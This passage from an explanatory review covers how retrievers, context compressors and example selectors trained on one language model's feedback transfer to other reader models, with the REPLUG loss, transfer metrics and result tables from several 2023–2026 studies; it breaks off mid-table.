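# Reusing retrievers, context compressors and input selectors with models they were not trained for

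## What are learned preprocessing components, and how are they trained against a model?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on the text in its input. In many working systems, the user writes only a small part of that input. Before the large model runs, smaller trained models search a document collection, discard most of the results and shorten the rest. A component is any trained module that chooses, shortens or rewrites a language model's input. The reader is the language model that receives the component's output and produces the answer.

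Developers often train a component on feedback from one language model and then use it with others. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Augmentation-Adapted Retriever Improves Generalization of Language Models as Generic Plug-In*, called the model that supplies the training signal the source model, and a different model that later uses the trained component the target model. During training, the component may learn what makes a passage useful to any language model. It may also pick up preferences that suit only the source model, along with unintended biases and security weaknesses. Experiments are needed to determine how much of each carries over to a target model.

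### One question on its way to an answer

Suppose a user types the query "Who discovered penicillin?" into a system that answers from Wikipedia. A retriever ranks the documents in the collection for that query and passes on the top few. Most retrievers are built around an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts on related subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. The system computes the document vectors in advance, computes the query's vector when the query arrives, and ranks documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. For the penicillin query, the retriever might return a long history of antibiotics, a biography of Alexander Fleming, a timeline of medical discoveries and a page on penicillin allergy.

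Some systems pass the retriever's output to an input selector, a component that keeps some of the candidate inputs and drops the rest. *EffComp* (Tungsununtham, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2026) uses a reranker for this. The retriever returns thirty passages, the reranker scores each one, and the system keeps ten. To score a passage, the reranker processes it together with the query instead of comparing two precomputed vectors. Candidates can also be files for a coding assistant, worked examples for a prompt, or software tools. In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (2026), the candidates are tools, and a new retriever can supply the list without the selector being retrained.

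A small classifier, called a compressor, then marks every sentence in the ten passages as keep or drop. It keeps a sentence about Fleming noticing in 1928 that a mould had killed his bacteria, and drops one about his schooling. The remaining sentences go with the query to the reader, here Google's Gemma-2-9B. Giving a reader retrieved documents along with the question is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, one version of the pipeline cut the retrieved text about fortyfold, and Gemma still answered 36.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 34.6% with all thirty passages.

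Compressors output either text or vectors. A text compressor outputs words or sentences kept from the original, or a summary of it. In an example from *LLMLingua-2* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a clause in a council meeting record about consenting to the inclusion of certain properties shrinks to "Consent properties inclusion jurisdiction California Hero program". A vector compressor outputs a short series of vectors that go directly into the reader model and that people cannot read. *xRAG* (2024) compresses a whole document into the space of a single token. Researchers usually call the two kinds "hard" and "soft" compression, respectively.

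### How a component comes to depend on a source model

The most direct method is to give the source model a candidate passage, score the passage by its effect on the model's answer, and adjust the component accordingly. The score can be the likelihood that the model assigns to the correct answer, or a reward computed from the answer it writes. Developers do this because the passage most relevant to a question may not be the one that most helps the model answer it. *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about penicillin. A reranker trained on human relevance labels might prefer a long historical article, while the language model might do better with a short entry from a timeline.

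In imitation, the source model does the component's job itself and the component learns to copy the result. Pan and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to shorten meeting transcripts only by deleting unimportant words. They then labelled each original word as kept or dropped and trained a small classifier on the labels. GPT-4 did not always comply (in the council example it changed "consenting" to "consent" and reordered words), so they discarded the 5% of examples with the highest share of new words, as well as those whose labels matched the compressed text poorly. Training does not use a reader's answers, so the source model of an imitating component need never have been its reader.

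Yu and colleagues used a signal somewhere between scoring and imitation. They recorded how much attention a small source model, Flan-T5-Base, gave each retrieved document. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its input. They used the two documents with the most attention as positive training examples, along with documents that people had marked as relevant. They concede that the signal is imperfect because a model may attend more to readable text than to informative text.

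One component can depend on two source models at once. In *RECOMP*, Xu, Shi and Choi (2023) trained a summarizer on summaries written by GPT-3.5, after testing them with a second language model. If even the best summary made the correct continuation less likely than no summary did, they replaced it with an empty string in the training data. The summarizer therefore learns how to word its summaries from GPT-3.5's output and when to return nothing from the second model's results.

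Components trained by scoring or imitation output text (or a selection of texts), which any language model can take as input. Vector compressors depend more tightly on the source model because they write into its vector space. The one in *xRAG* trains a projector, a learned mapping from a document's embedding to the kind of vector the reader uses internally. The compressor in *Linear-Time Context Compression with State-Space Encoding* (Serra Ortega, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) produces keys and values, the stored vectors through which a model attends to earlier text, for every layer of one particular reader. A model with different layers or different weights can't use them. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) also note in *LatComm* that a stored key-value cache works only with the model that produced it. Their own method passes compressed vectors from one model to another, but it needs a trained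 bridge for each pair of models.

### The REPLUG loss

*REPLUG* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) trains a retriever on the likelihoods of a language model, GPT-3 Curie, without access to the model's weights. The trained version is called REPLUG LSR, for "LM-supervised retrieval".

Training starts from 800,000 pieces of ordinary text, each 256 tokens long. The first half of a piece is the context *x*, and the second half is the correct continuation *y*. The retriever finds the twenty documents most similar to *x*; call this set *D′*. Writing *s(d, x)* for the similarity between a document *d* and the context, the similarities become a probability distribution over the twenty documents:

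$$P_R(d \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(d,x)/\gamma}}{\sum_{d' \in D'} e^{s(d',x)/\gamma}}$$

The constant γ, the temperature, sets how sharply the distribution favours the top documents; a low value concentrates it. Next the source model processes *x* twenty times, each time with a different document in front, and returns the probability of the correct continuation *y*; call this probability *u(d)* for document *d*. These values give a second distribution over the same documents:

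$$Q(d \mid x, y) = \frac{\exp\big(u(d)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{d' \in D'} \exp\big(u(d')/\beta\big)}$$

Here β is another temperature. (Taken literally the formula would hardly work, since the probability of any exact run of 128 tokens is so close to zero that *Q* would come out flat. It makes practical sense if *u(d)* stands for a logarithmic or per-token score.) The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from *Q* to *P_R*, averaged over a batch *B* of contexts:

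$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{x \in B} \sum_{d \in D'} P_R(d \mid x)\, \log \frac{P_R(d \mid x)}{Q(d \mid x, y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows quickly when the retriever gives high probability to a document that has low probability under *Q*. In an invented example with three documents, the retriever's distribution is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the source model's likelihoods imply (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), so the divergence is about 0.34. If an update moves the retriever to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the divergence falls to about 0.03. Training updates only the retriever's weights. These updates make its document vectors out of date, so Shi and colleagues recomputed the vectors every 3,000 steps in a run of 25,000.

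An earlier version of this idea appears in *Atlas* (2022), which trained a retriever to predict how much each document would lower the language model's perplexity, a measure that falls as the model gives the correct text a higher probability. *Atlas* trained the retriever and the language model together, whereas REPLUG keeps the language model fixed and trains only the retriever.

In this training, the retriever learns which documents are useful only from *Q*, which depends on Curie's existing knowledge. If Curie predicts a continuation equally well with any of the twenty documents, *Q* is uniform, and the loss pushes the retriever to score them equally. A model with different gaps in its knowledge might have predicted the continuation much better with one of those documents than with the others.

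### Training by reinforcement learning

Likelihood matching requires the source model's token probabilities, which some commercial services do not return. Reinforcement learning needs only the text of the answer. The component makes a choice, the source model answers, and a formula converts the answer into a reward. The training algorithm then makes choices that led to high rewards more likely.

Tungsununtham and colleagues train their sentence selector this way, after a first phase that teaches it to keep sentences containing the answer. For each question, the selector samples several patterns of kept and dropped sentences, and Gemma answers from the sentences kept in each. A correct answer earns a reward and a wrong answer earns a penalty, both of which grow as the text gets shorter. The algorithm then compares the patterns for the same question. If at least one led to a correct answer,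 the shortest successful text scores best, and the selector shifts towards dropping more sentences. If all of them failed, the longest text scores best, and the selector shifts towards keeping more.

The source model also influences this component before any reward is computed. Tungsununtham and colleagues remove training questions that Gemma cannot answer even with all the sentences, since compression could hardly help, and questions it can answer with none, since the selector would learn to drop everything. The selector therefore trains only on questions that Gemma can answer with the sentences but not without them, and filtering with another model would leave a different set.

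Some rewards can be computed without a correct answer. *Discrete Prompt Compression with Reinforcement Learning* (Jung and Kim, 2023) runs a source model on both the full prompt and the shortened one, and rewards deletions that leave the two responses similar. This method needs no labelled data, but it treats the source model's output as the standard even when that output is wrong. Wu and colleagues use reference answers to train their reranker. They subtract from each reward the score that the original reranker's choices would have earned, so that training credits only improvements.

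### Measuring what carries over

Two quantities help in comparing results. Let *S₀* be the source model's score without the component and *S_c* its score with it. Let *T₀* and *T_c* be the target model's scores without and with the same component, and let *T\** be the target model's score with a component trained for the target model itself. Then

$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{T_c - T_0}{S_c - S_0} \qquad\qquad \text{tailoring gap} = T^{*} - T_c$$

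Retained gain is the improvement a component gives the target model, as a share of the improvement it gave the source model. The tailoring gap is how much better the target model would do with a component trained for it than with the reused one.

An invented example shows why both measures are necessary. A component raises the source model's accuracy from 50% to 60% and the target model's from 62% to 68%, so the retained gain is 6/10, or 60%. If a component trained for the target model would have reached 69%, the tailoring gap is one point. The target model has received six of the seven points available to it, and the retained gain is low because the target model was stronger to begin with and had less to gain. If the tailored component would have reached 75%, the retained gain is still 60%, but the tailoring gap is seven points, which indicates a real mismatch between the reused component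 and the target model.

"Without the component" needs to be defined for each comparison. For a retriever, it can mean giving the model no documents or giving it the documents an untuned retriever would have found. The second baseline isolates the effect of the source model's feedback, because even an untuned retriever usually helps. For a compressor, the fairest baseline is often a generic compressor set to the same length. Serra Ortega and colleagues report a related figure, which scales a reader's score from 0 with no context to 100 with the full context, but it describes one reader rather than a transfer between two.

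Xu and colleagues came close to measuring a real tailoring gap. From a set of retrieved documents, they picked the single sentence that most raised the likelihood of the correct continuation and gave it to the language model GPT-J. GPT-J's perplexity fell from 11.44 without retrieval to 9.92 when they picked sentences using its own likelihoods, and to 10.22 when they used those of the much smaller GPT-2. The gap is 0.30, so using GPT-2's likelihoods gave about 80% of the improvement that using GPT-J's did. These are best-case picks made with the correct continuation in view, so a trained component would do worse in both cases.

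### Why components get reused

Even if a tailored component is at least somewhat better, developers often cannot train one for every model. Many leading models are available only through an interface that accepts and returns text, so the component and model cannot be trained together. Even open models can be too expensive to adapt. Shi and colleagues estimated in 2023 that fine-tuning the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM would require 72 processors at $15,000 each, or a little over $1 million. Training only the component costs far less, but a large source model must still process every training example, and Yu and colleagues estimate that using the target model as its own source can triple the training budget.

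A supplier who publishes a retriever does not know which models its users will connect to it, and a company that replaces its main model every few months would have to repeat the training each time. A component can therefore end up working with models it was not trained for, as in *LongAttnComp* (2026). Its compressor contains the first thirteen layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, and prepares text for DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, three unrelated and more recent models.

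### Delivery and effect

A retriever or text compressor computes its output from the query and the candidate texts alone. If a developer changes the reader, the model that reads this output, but keeps the same query and collection, the new reader receives the same sentences in the same order. Every reader therefore also receives the component's quirks, which are regular preferences that its task does not call for, whether they come from the source model or the training data. For example, if training against a model that copes poorly with long passages has biased a retriever towards short ones, every later reader will get short passages. This delivery of quirks follows from how the system is built, so no experiment is needed to establish it.

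The quirk's effect, meaning whether it changes the answer, does depend on the reader. A model that learned about Fleming in training will name him whatever the retriever sends, while another may have needed the long article. An auditor can therefore look for quirks by examining the component alone, but has to run each reader to find out how those quirks affect its answers.

In systems where the reader writes its own search queries, a new reader will send different queries, so the retriever will return different documents even though it has not changed. A vector compressor delivers nothing to a new reader until somebody trains a new connection between them, and that connection may introduce quirks of its own.

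The same prepared input can affect models very differently. In *Clarify, Then Focus*, Arbuzov, Dave and colleagues (2026) rewrote customer-service calls as short, labelled statements, selected the relevant ones, and gave identical selections to nine language models, which had to judge whether the company should stop offering the caller a product. They scored the judgements by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and misses. Compared with the raw transcripts, the prepared input raised GLM-4.7-Flash's score from 0.45 to 0.79, left Claude Haiku 4.5's at 0.82, and lowered Llama-3.3-70B's from 0.80 to 0.75 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.70 to 0.56. The test had only 66 calls, 17 of them positive, so Llama's drop could easily be chance, but the difference between GLM's gain and Qwen's loss is harder to explain that way.

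A question-answering experiment in *When Rerankers Work Together* (2026) shows the same pattern. With the same two-stage selector, a Gemma model answered 31.72% of the questions correctly and a Llama model 21.84%. The Llama model did better with a simpler selector, answering 26.55% correctly. The amount of relevant evidence that survived selection left a substantial part of the variation in accuracy unexplained.

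## Does a retriever trained on one model's feedback help other models?

In most published experiments, a retriever trained on one model's feedback also improved the answers of models not used in its training. Much of that improvement comes from retrieval itself, and the retriever would have provided it even without the feedback training. The feedback training often adds a point of accuracy or less, though it adds more in recent work on search agents. Few researchers have checked how much better a retriever trained for the target model would have done.

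The best-known experiments date from 2023 and used Flan-T5, InstructGPT, Codex and early versions of ChatGPT as readers. Newer models have since replaced these, so the results are better evidence of how the gain divides up than of how large it would be today.

### Separating retrieval from adapted training

Yu and colleagues built their Augmentation-Adapted Retriever (AAR) from two existing retrievers, ANCE and Contriever. Both had already been trained on MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries for which people marked the relevant passages. Yu and colleagues trained them further on the same queries, combining the human labels with the attention signal from Flan-T5 Base, a model with 250 million parameters. The negative examples were documents in the retriever's own top hundred results that neither the labels nor the attention signal had picked out. They then used the trained retriever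 with larger Flan-T5 models and with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, InstructGPT scored 60.2% without retrieval and 62.2% with AAR. On PopQA, which asks mostly about obscure people and things, its score rose from 34.7% to 52.0%. These gains combine the effect of retrieval itself with the effect of AAR's training. For MMLU, the paper's appendix also gives scores with the two original retrievers, so readers can separate these effects.

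| Reader | No retrieval | ANCE, original | ANCE, adapted | Contriever, original | Contriever, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Base (source) | 36.1 | 43.0 | 44.8 | 43.7 | 44.4 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 44.8 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 51.2 | 55.3 | 56.2 | 56.4 | 56.7 |
| InstructGPT | 60.2 | 61.6 | 62.2 | 60.5 | 61.5 |

For InstructGPT with ANCE, retrieval accounts for 1.4 points of the 2.0-point gain and adapted training for 0.6, or about nine of the 1,531 evaluation questions. Adaptation raised the score in all eight pairs, which would be unlikely by chance alone, but the individual differences are too small to give a reliable estimate of the retained gain. InstructGPT's improvement over the original retriever was 33% of the source model's with ANCE and 143% with Contriever.

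Yu and colleagues tested whether extra training would help regardless of the feedback by retraining the retriever, ANCE, on different sets of positive examples. Documents marked by people, which ANCE had already learned from, gave the worst results. Documents the source model preferred gave better results, and combining the two sets gave the best. Early in training, ANCE got sharply worse at ranking the human-marked passages while the reader's answers gradually improved, so ANCE was evidently learning something the human labels had not taught it.

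The PopQA gain is harder to divide because Yu and colleagues show the original retrievers' scores only in a chart and describe the pattern as similar to that on MMLU. In their other results, the starting retriever seems to matter a good deal. InstructGPT reached 52.0% with the adapted ANCE but only 43.9% with the adapted Contriever, although both retrievers had learned from the same source model. A rival system that combined the original Contriever with passages written by the language model scored 43.3%.

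Two weaker readers, the 1.3-billion-parameter versions of OPT and GPT-Neo, gained about 20 points on PopQA with the adapted ANCE but only about one point on MMLU. Both scored close to 25% on MMLU with or without retrieval, the score expected from guessing among four options, so their MMLU results are weak evidence about the retriever.

### Which REPLUG results are transfers?

Shi and colleagues tested their retriever, REPLUG LSR, with eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. They measured bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of a text using the model's predictions; lower is better. They report an average improvement of 4.7% with the original Contriever and 7.7% with the version trained on feedback. (The eight individual figures for the original retriever average 4.9%.)

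They take the difference as evidence for adapting a retriever to the target model. But only GPT-3 Curie supervised the training, so seven of the eight results measure transfer to other models. The experiment is therefore more informative about reuse than its summary suggests. Feedback training lowered Curie's score from 0.85 to 0.82 bits per byte and lowered the other seven models' scores by 0.02 to 0.06, so there is no sign that Curie benefited more than the rest.

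That comparison is imprecise because Shi and colleagues give the scores to only two decimal places. Rounding alone could put the share of the gain retained for Davinci, the largest model, anywhere from 25% to 150%. The comparison is also narrow, since all eight readers came from OpenAI and the training and test texts came from the same dataset, the Pile.

Codex, an OpenAI model for code, provides a harder test, because here the task was answering questions and the documents came from Wikipedia.

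| Test | Codex alone | Original retriever | Retriever trained on Curie's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.3 | 71.4 | 71.8 |
| Natural Questions | 40.6 | 44.7 | 45.5 |
| TriviaQA | 73.6 | 76.8 | 77.3 |

Feedback training accounted for 11% to 16% of the total improvement on these tests. Shi and colleagues also showed that retrieval helps OPT and BLOOM, two model families from other developers, but they used the original retriever, so those results don't show whether a retriever trained on Curie's feedback helps other families.

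### Worked examples for a prompt

Some retrievers search a pool of solved problems and place the most useful ones in the prompt as examples. In *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained one such retriever, CEIL, on feedback from the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo. For each training problem, they sampled 50 sets of 16 examples and recorded the probability GPT-Neo assigned to the correct answer after each set. They trained CEIL to rank the sets by this probability. CEIL scores each set as a whole, favouring examples that are relevant to the problem and different from one another, since near-duplicates waste space in the prompt.

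Ye and colleagues then used their selector, CEIL, with Codex. Their baseline picks the examples whose embeddings are most similar to the problem's, without feedback from any language model. On GeoQuery, a test of turning questions about US geography into database queries, replacing the baseline with CEIL raised GPT-Neo's accuracy from 66.8% to 73.2% and Codex's from 91.8% to 93.2%. Codex's gain was 22% as large as GPT-Neo's and amounts to four of the 280 questions.

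Other tests gave very different ratios. When the GeoQuery test items were longer than the training items, GPT-Neo gained 1.1 points and Codex 4.5. On SMCalFlow, where the model turns everyday requests into programs, CEIL raised GPT-Neo from 31.9% to 60.3% on requests that stayed within one topic, but Codex only from 80.8% to 81.4%. On the same requests, an earlier learned selector, EPR, gained almost 26 points over the generic baseline with GPT-Neo and nothing with Codex.

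A weak reader probably needs an example that closely matches the program it has to write, while a strong one can do well with any reasonable set of examples. If so, the low retained gain does not mean that the selector chose the wrong examples for Codex.

### Search agents with a new reader

In 2025, researchers began to train search agents in the same way. A search agent is a language model that writes its own queries, examines the results and decides whether to search again. The agent is the trained component, and a separate, fixed reader writes the answer.

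Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3*, trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent with Qwen2.5-14B as the reader. The reward was the reader's accuracy with the documents the agent retrieved minus its accuracy with the top three results of a plain search. Training needed about 2,400 examples, all of them questions that the reader got wrong after the plain search. They then gave the agent's documents to two other readers. The scores below are averages over six sets of general-knowledge questions.

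| Reader | Plain search | Untrained 7B agent (IRCoT) | Search-R1, 3B | Search-R1, 7B | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (source for s3) | 50.6 | 53.1 | 48.8 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.5 | 51.6 | 43.6 | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 51.1 | 54.0 | 46.1 | 57.8 | 58.9 |

Compared with plain search, s3 added 7.0 points for its source model, 7.6 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.8 for Claude 3 Haiku. The untrained agent is a stronger baseline because it also searches in several rounds, though it has received no feedback. s3 beat it by 4.5 points for both Qwen models and 4.9 for Claude. The benefit carried over in full, even to a model from a different company. The Claude result is slightly weaker evidence because Claude 3 Haiku also helped to mark the answers, including its own.

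Search-R1 is a different kind of agent, a single model trained both to search and to answer. Jiang and colleagues gave the documents it found to the three readers. Documents from the 7-billion-parameter version helped every reader, but those from the 3-billion-parameter version made every reader do worse than with a plain search. The experiment did not include an untrained agent of the smaller size, so it cannot show whether the training caused the harm or the small model was already a poor searcher.

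*AI-SearchPlanner* (Mei, Yang and Chen, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent with Qwen3-32B as its reader. The reader graded the agent's search steps, and its answers determined the main reward. That reward was highest, at 1.5, when the reader answered correctly after the agent's search but had failed both alone and with a plain search. It was zero when the agent's search turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

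The agent raised Qwen3-32B's average accuracy over seven question sets from 53.9% with plain search to 59.7%. An untrained agent reached 54.7%, so training produced most of the gain. With the new readers, the trained agent beat plain search by 9.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 7.5 for DeepSeek-V3 and 2.8 for DeepSeek-R1. Mei and colleagues did not test an untrained agent with these readers, so it is unclear how much of these gains came from training.

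The agent also lowered some scores, which the averages don't show. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the agent's documents raised Qwen3-32B's score from 73.7% with no retrieval to 80.0%, but lowered DeepSeek-V3's from 87.0% to 83.3% and DeepSeek-R1's from 90.3% to 88.0%. Both DeepSeek models already answered most of the questions correctly without retrieval, and the documents seem to have led them to wrong answers on some. The reward penalized searches that caused Qwen3-32B to miss a question it could have answered without the agent, but it didn't account for which questions the DeepSeek models could answer.

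This matters for newer readers, which tend to store more facts. In the experiment, plain search raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 18 points and DeepSeek-R1's by half a point. An agent trained with a weaker reader may therefore keep searching for facts that its new reader already stores. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Haiku are no longer current, so the experiment could give different results with a late-2026 model.

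*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) tested critics, which give a language model feedback while it works on a question. Critics trained with Qwen3-4B improved three models they had not encountered in training. One of these models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, solved 28.4% of a set of multi-step questions without a critic, 34.8% with an untrained Qwen3-4B as critic and 41.6% with the trained one. The untrained critic thus produced roughly half of the improvement. Critics write advice and do not choose documents, but this experiment compares the trained component with a generic one, which many retriever studies do not do.

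### How much better would a tailored component be?

None of the results above includes a component trained for the target model, so none of them gives the tailoring gap.

Yu and colleagues found that training AAR on the target model's own feedback, instead of feedback from another model in the same family, did not significantly improve MMLU accuracy. They could not test this for InstructGPT because AAR uses attention weights from models with Flan-T5's design, and OpenAI never released InstructGPT's weights. The accuracy difference between the two sources of feedback is therefore small within one model family, but unknown when Flan-T5 provides the feedback and InstructGPT is the target.

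Ye and colleagues also trained a version of CEIL for GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and compared it with the version trained for GPT-Neo. The two performed about equally well with GPT2-XL on several tasks. On MRPC, where the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, the version trained for GPT-Neo did better. Ye and colleagues suggest that it may have brought extra knowledge that GPT2-XL's own feedback could not supply. GPT-Neo is the larger model, so its feedback may have been more accurate. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were only 408 test pairs.

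The most complete measurements come from Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model-Aware In-Context Learning for Code Generation*. Their selector, LAIL, picks solved programming problems to include in a prompt. For each training problem, a keyword search shortlists fifty candidates, and the source model scores each by how probable it makes the correct program. LAIL trains on the five best as positive examples and the five worst as negative ones. Li and colleagues trained one selector with CodeGen, an open model with 16 billion parameters, and another with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, then used each selector with the other model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt. "Best generic" is the highest score among the selectors they tested that had not been trained this way.

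| Reader and language | Random examples | Best generic | LAIL trained for the other model | LAIL trained for this reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Java | 47.9 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 53.1 |
| GPT-3.5, Python | 43.0 | 49.2 | 48.2 | 50.6 |
| GPT-3.5, C++ | 50.0 | 53.3 | 52.2 | 54.7 |
| CodeGen, Java | 15.7 | 17.7 | 19.3 | 21.3 |
| CodeGen, Python | 15.2 | 17.4 | 17.4 | 18.6 |
| CodeGen, C++ | 15.7 | 18.2 | 18.4 | 19.1 |

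The tailored selector won in all six cases, by 0.7 to 2.5 points. These margins are small for tests of 435 to 500 problems, but their direction is consistent. Li and colleagues call the transfer satisfying, but they compare the exchanged selectors only with random examples. The result is much less favourable when the comparison is with the best generic selector. With GPT-3.5, the selector trained for CodeGen did worse than a generic one on both Python and C++, so a developer would have done better to skip the training.

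Whether this counts as a successful transfer therefore depends on the baseline. Almost any sensible selector looks reusable when compared with random examples, but a developer could install a good generic selector immediately and for free.

Components that write advice also appear to work best with the model they were trained for. In *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025), an adviser trained with GPT-4o mini raised Claude 4.5 Haiku's score on a translation test from 40.2 to 45.1, but such advisers helped most with their original model. *Beyond Experience Retrieval* (2026) describes a module that writes notes on past experience for a fixed model. After training with Qwen3-4B, the module gave only limited help to a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which reached 27.9%, compared with 44.8% for Qwen3-4B with the module.

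### Choosing a source model

For developers who can train a selector only once, Li and colleagues' results with ChatGPT favour using feedback from a model similar to the target. ChatGPT could not supply its own feedback because it did not return the probabilities that LAIL needs. It solved more problems, by 0.6 to 1.2 points, with the selector trained on GPT-3.5's feedback than with the one trained on CodeGen's. Li and colleagues attribute this to the similar abilities of ChatGPT and GPT-3.5. But GPT-3.5 was also much stronger than CodeGen, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of similarity from that of strength.

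Other results suggest that a stronger source is not always better. Yu and colleagues found that Flan-T5 Base was a better source than the larger Flan-T5 Large when the target was small, and about as good when the target was large. In *QAgent* (2025), a search agent earned higher rewards during training with a 7-billion-parameter reader than with a 3-billion-parameter one, but the agent trained with the smaller reader generalized slightly better. The rewards were higher because the larger reader already had more knowledge, and the agent learns little from rewards earned that way.

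Developers could also train with several source models at once, as *Beyond Experience Retrieval* proposes. Salemi (2024) set up a large experiment similar to this in *Towards a Search Engine for Machines*, where 18 retrieval-augmented systems helped train one shared search engine that 18 others then used.

### Changing the task or the documents

A developer who reuses a retriever with a new reader often also changes the kinds of questions asked or the collection searched, and these changes can matter more than the choice of source model. With Flan-T5 Base as reader, AAR scored 37.7% on PopQA when it searched Wikipedia but 13.6% when it searched the MS MARCO passages, many of which lack the necessary facts.

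The search agents helped much less on medical questions than on general ones. With Claude 3 Haiku as reader, the larger Search-R1 agent beat plain search by 6.7 points on general questions but trailed it by 1.6 points on medical questions, even though it searched the same collection. The advantage of s3 over plain search shrank from 7.8 points to 3.2. The reader was the same for both sets of questions, so a mismatch between models cannot explain the decline.

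*Learning Evidence Highlighting for Frozen LLMs* (2026) reports a comparable loss for a component that marks the important passages in a text. When trained on HotpotQA, the component improved the reader's exact-match score on another question set, SQuAD 2.0, by 3.6%. A version trained on SQuAD 2.0 improved it by 12.8%. Ye and colleagues found that selectors trained to judge how one sentence bears on another barely helped with other kinds of task, even when the language model stayed the same.

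## Do different models find the same passages useful?

A retriever trained on one model's feedback can help another model only if the two models benefit from some of the same passages. Two studies of this overlap seem to conflict. Yu and colleagues found that different models attended most to largely the same documents, which would explain why a retriever trained with one model also works with others. In *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for passages that turned a wrong answer into a right one, and concluded that the passages useful to one model are not the best ones for another.

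Both results can be true. Two models may identify the same passage as answering a question even though only one of them needs it, because the other can answer from its training alone. This seems to explain much of the disagreement that Zhang and colleagues measured, while differences in how models process text seem to explain a smaller part.

### Agreement about which documents matter

For each question from MS MARCO, a retriever supplied ten documents, and a Flan-T5 model picked the two to which it gave the most attention. Yu and colleagues compared the picks of Flan-T5 models of different sizes with one another and with the passages that people had marked as relevant. Their overlap between two sets of documents, *D₁* and *D₂*, is the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them:

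$$O = \frac{|D_1 \cap D_2|}{|D_1 \cup D_2|}$$

When two models pick two documents each, the overlap for a question is 0 if the pairs share no documents, 1/3 if they share one and 1 if they are identical. The average overlap between models was over 55%, far above the 14% expected from random pairs. Two models could reach 55% by picking the same pair for a third of the questions and sharing one document for the rest.

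The overlap between models and people was only about 13%. The contrast with 55% exaggerates the difference, because people usually marked a single passage per question (Zhang and colleagues count 1.1 in the part of MS MARCO they use), and one marked passage and two picked documents can overlap by 50% at most. If the figures are averages over questions, 13% means that the model's two picks included the marked passage for about a quarter of the questions. Random picks would include it for a fifth at most. The models' attention still had little to do with what people had marked, which helps to explain why the retriever became worse at ranking human-marked passages early in its training.

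All the models in the overlap analysis belong to the Flan-T5 family. They share a design and much of their training, so they can be expected to attend to similar text. The overlap was generally higher between models closer in size. The analysis does not show whether Flan-T5 and InstructGPT benefit from the same passages, although the retriever trained with Flan-T5 did slightly improve InstructGPT's exam answers.

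### Documents without the exact answer

Yu and colleagues give two examples of people and a model favoring different passages. For a question about what happens if you miss your cruise ship, people marked a passage advising passengers to talk to the port agents in the terminal. The model attended most to a passage explaining that the cruise line does not pay for travel to the next port. For "what is annexation?", people chose a general definition, the joining of a lesser thing to a larger one, while the model's top document described one state taking another's territory by force.

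The exact reference answer appeared in 13.0% of the human-preferred documents and 0.6% of the model-preferred ones. To test whether this mattered, Yu and colleagues trained one retriever on each kind of document, deleted the exact answer wherever it occurred in the retrieved text, and measured how well the reader still answered. Both retrievers had helped the reader before the deletion, but the reader's score fell further afterwards with the retriever trained on human-preferred documents. Yu and colleagues conclude that model-preferred documents help by offering other perspectives on the question, whereas search users want the full information.

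The test supports this conclusion only weakly. Only 0.6% of the documents in the set contain an exact answer, so deleting those answers could hardly have lowered the score much. MS MARCO's reference answers are also often whole sentences, and deleting exact matches leaves the same information in place where a document words it differently. Annotators wrote those answers from the passages they marked, which makes an exact match more likely in the human-preferred set.

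The test shows that a document can help a model without containing the reference answer word for word. Checking only whether retrieved documents contain the answer string could therefore underrate a retriever trained on model feedback.

### Passages that turn a wrong answer into a right one

Zhang and colleagues define usefulness by its effect on the answer. For a question *q*, a passage *d* and a model *L*, they compare the accuracy of the model's answer with the passage and without any passage (∅):

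$$u(d) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{Acc}(L(q,d)) > \mathrm{Acc}(L(q,\varnothing)) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In this evaluation, an answer is correct if it contains the expected short answer, such as a name or date, so accuracy on a single question is either 0 or 1. A passage therefore counts as useful only if the model fails without it and succeeds with it. If the model can already answer the question, no passage counts as useful to it, however good the passage is. A passage that turns a right answer into a wrong one scores 0, the same as one that changes nothing.

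Zhang and colleagues applied the definition to Llama-3.1-8B and to three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The questions came from Natural Questions (real Google searches), TriviaQA and the factual part of MS MARCO. The candidates for each question were the top twenty results of a standard retriever, BGE-M3, plus the passages people had marked. Each model answered each question with one candidate at a time. They then gave each model all of its useful passages for a question and measured its accuracy again. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions answered correctly.

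| Passages given to the reader | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
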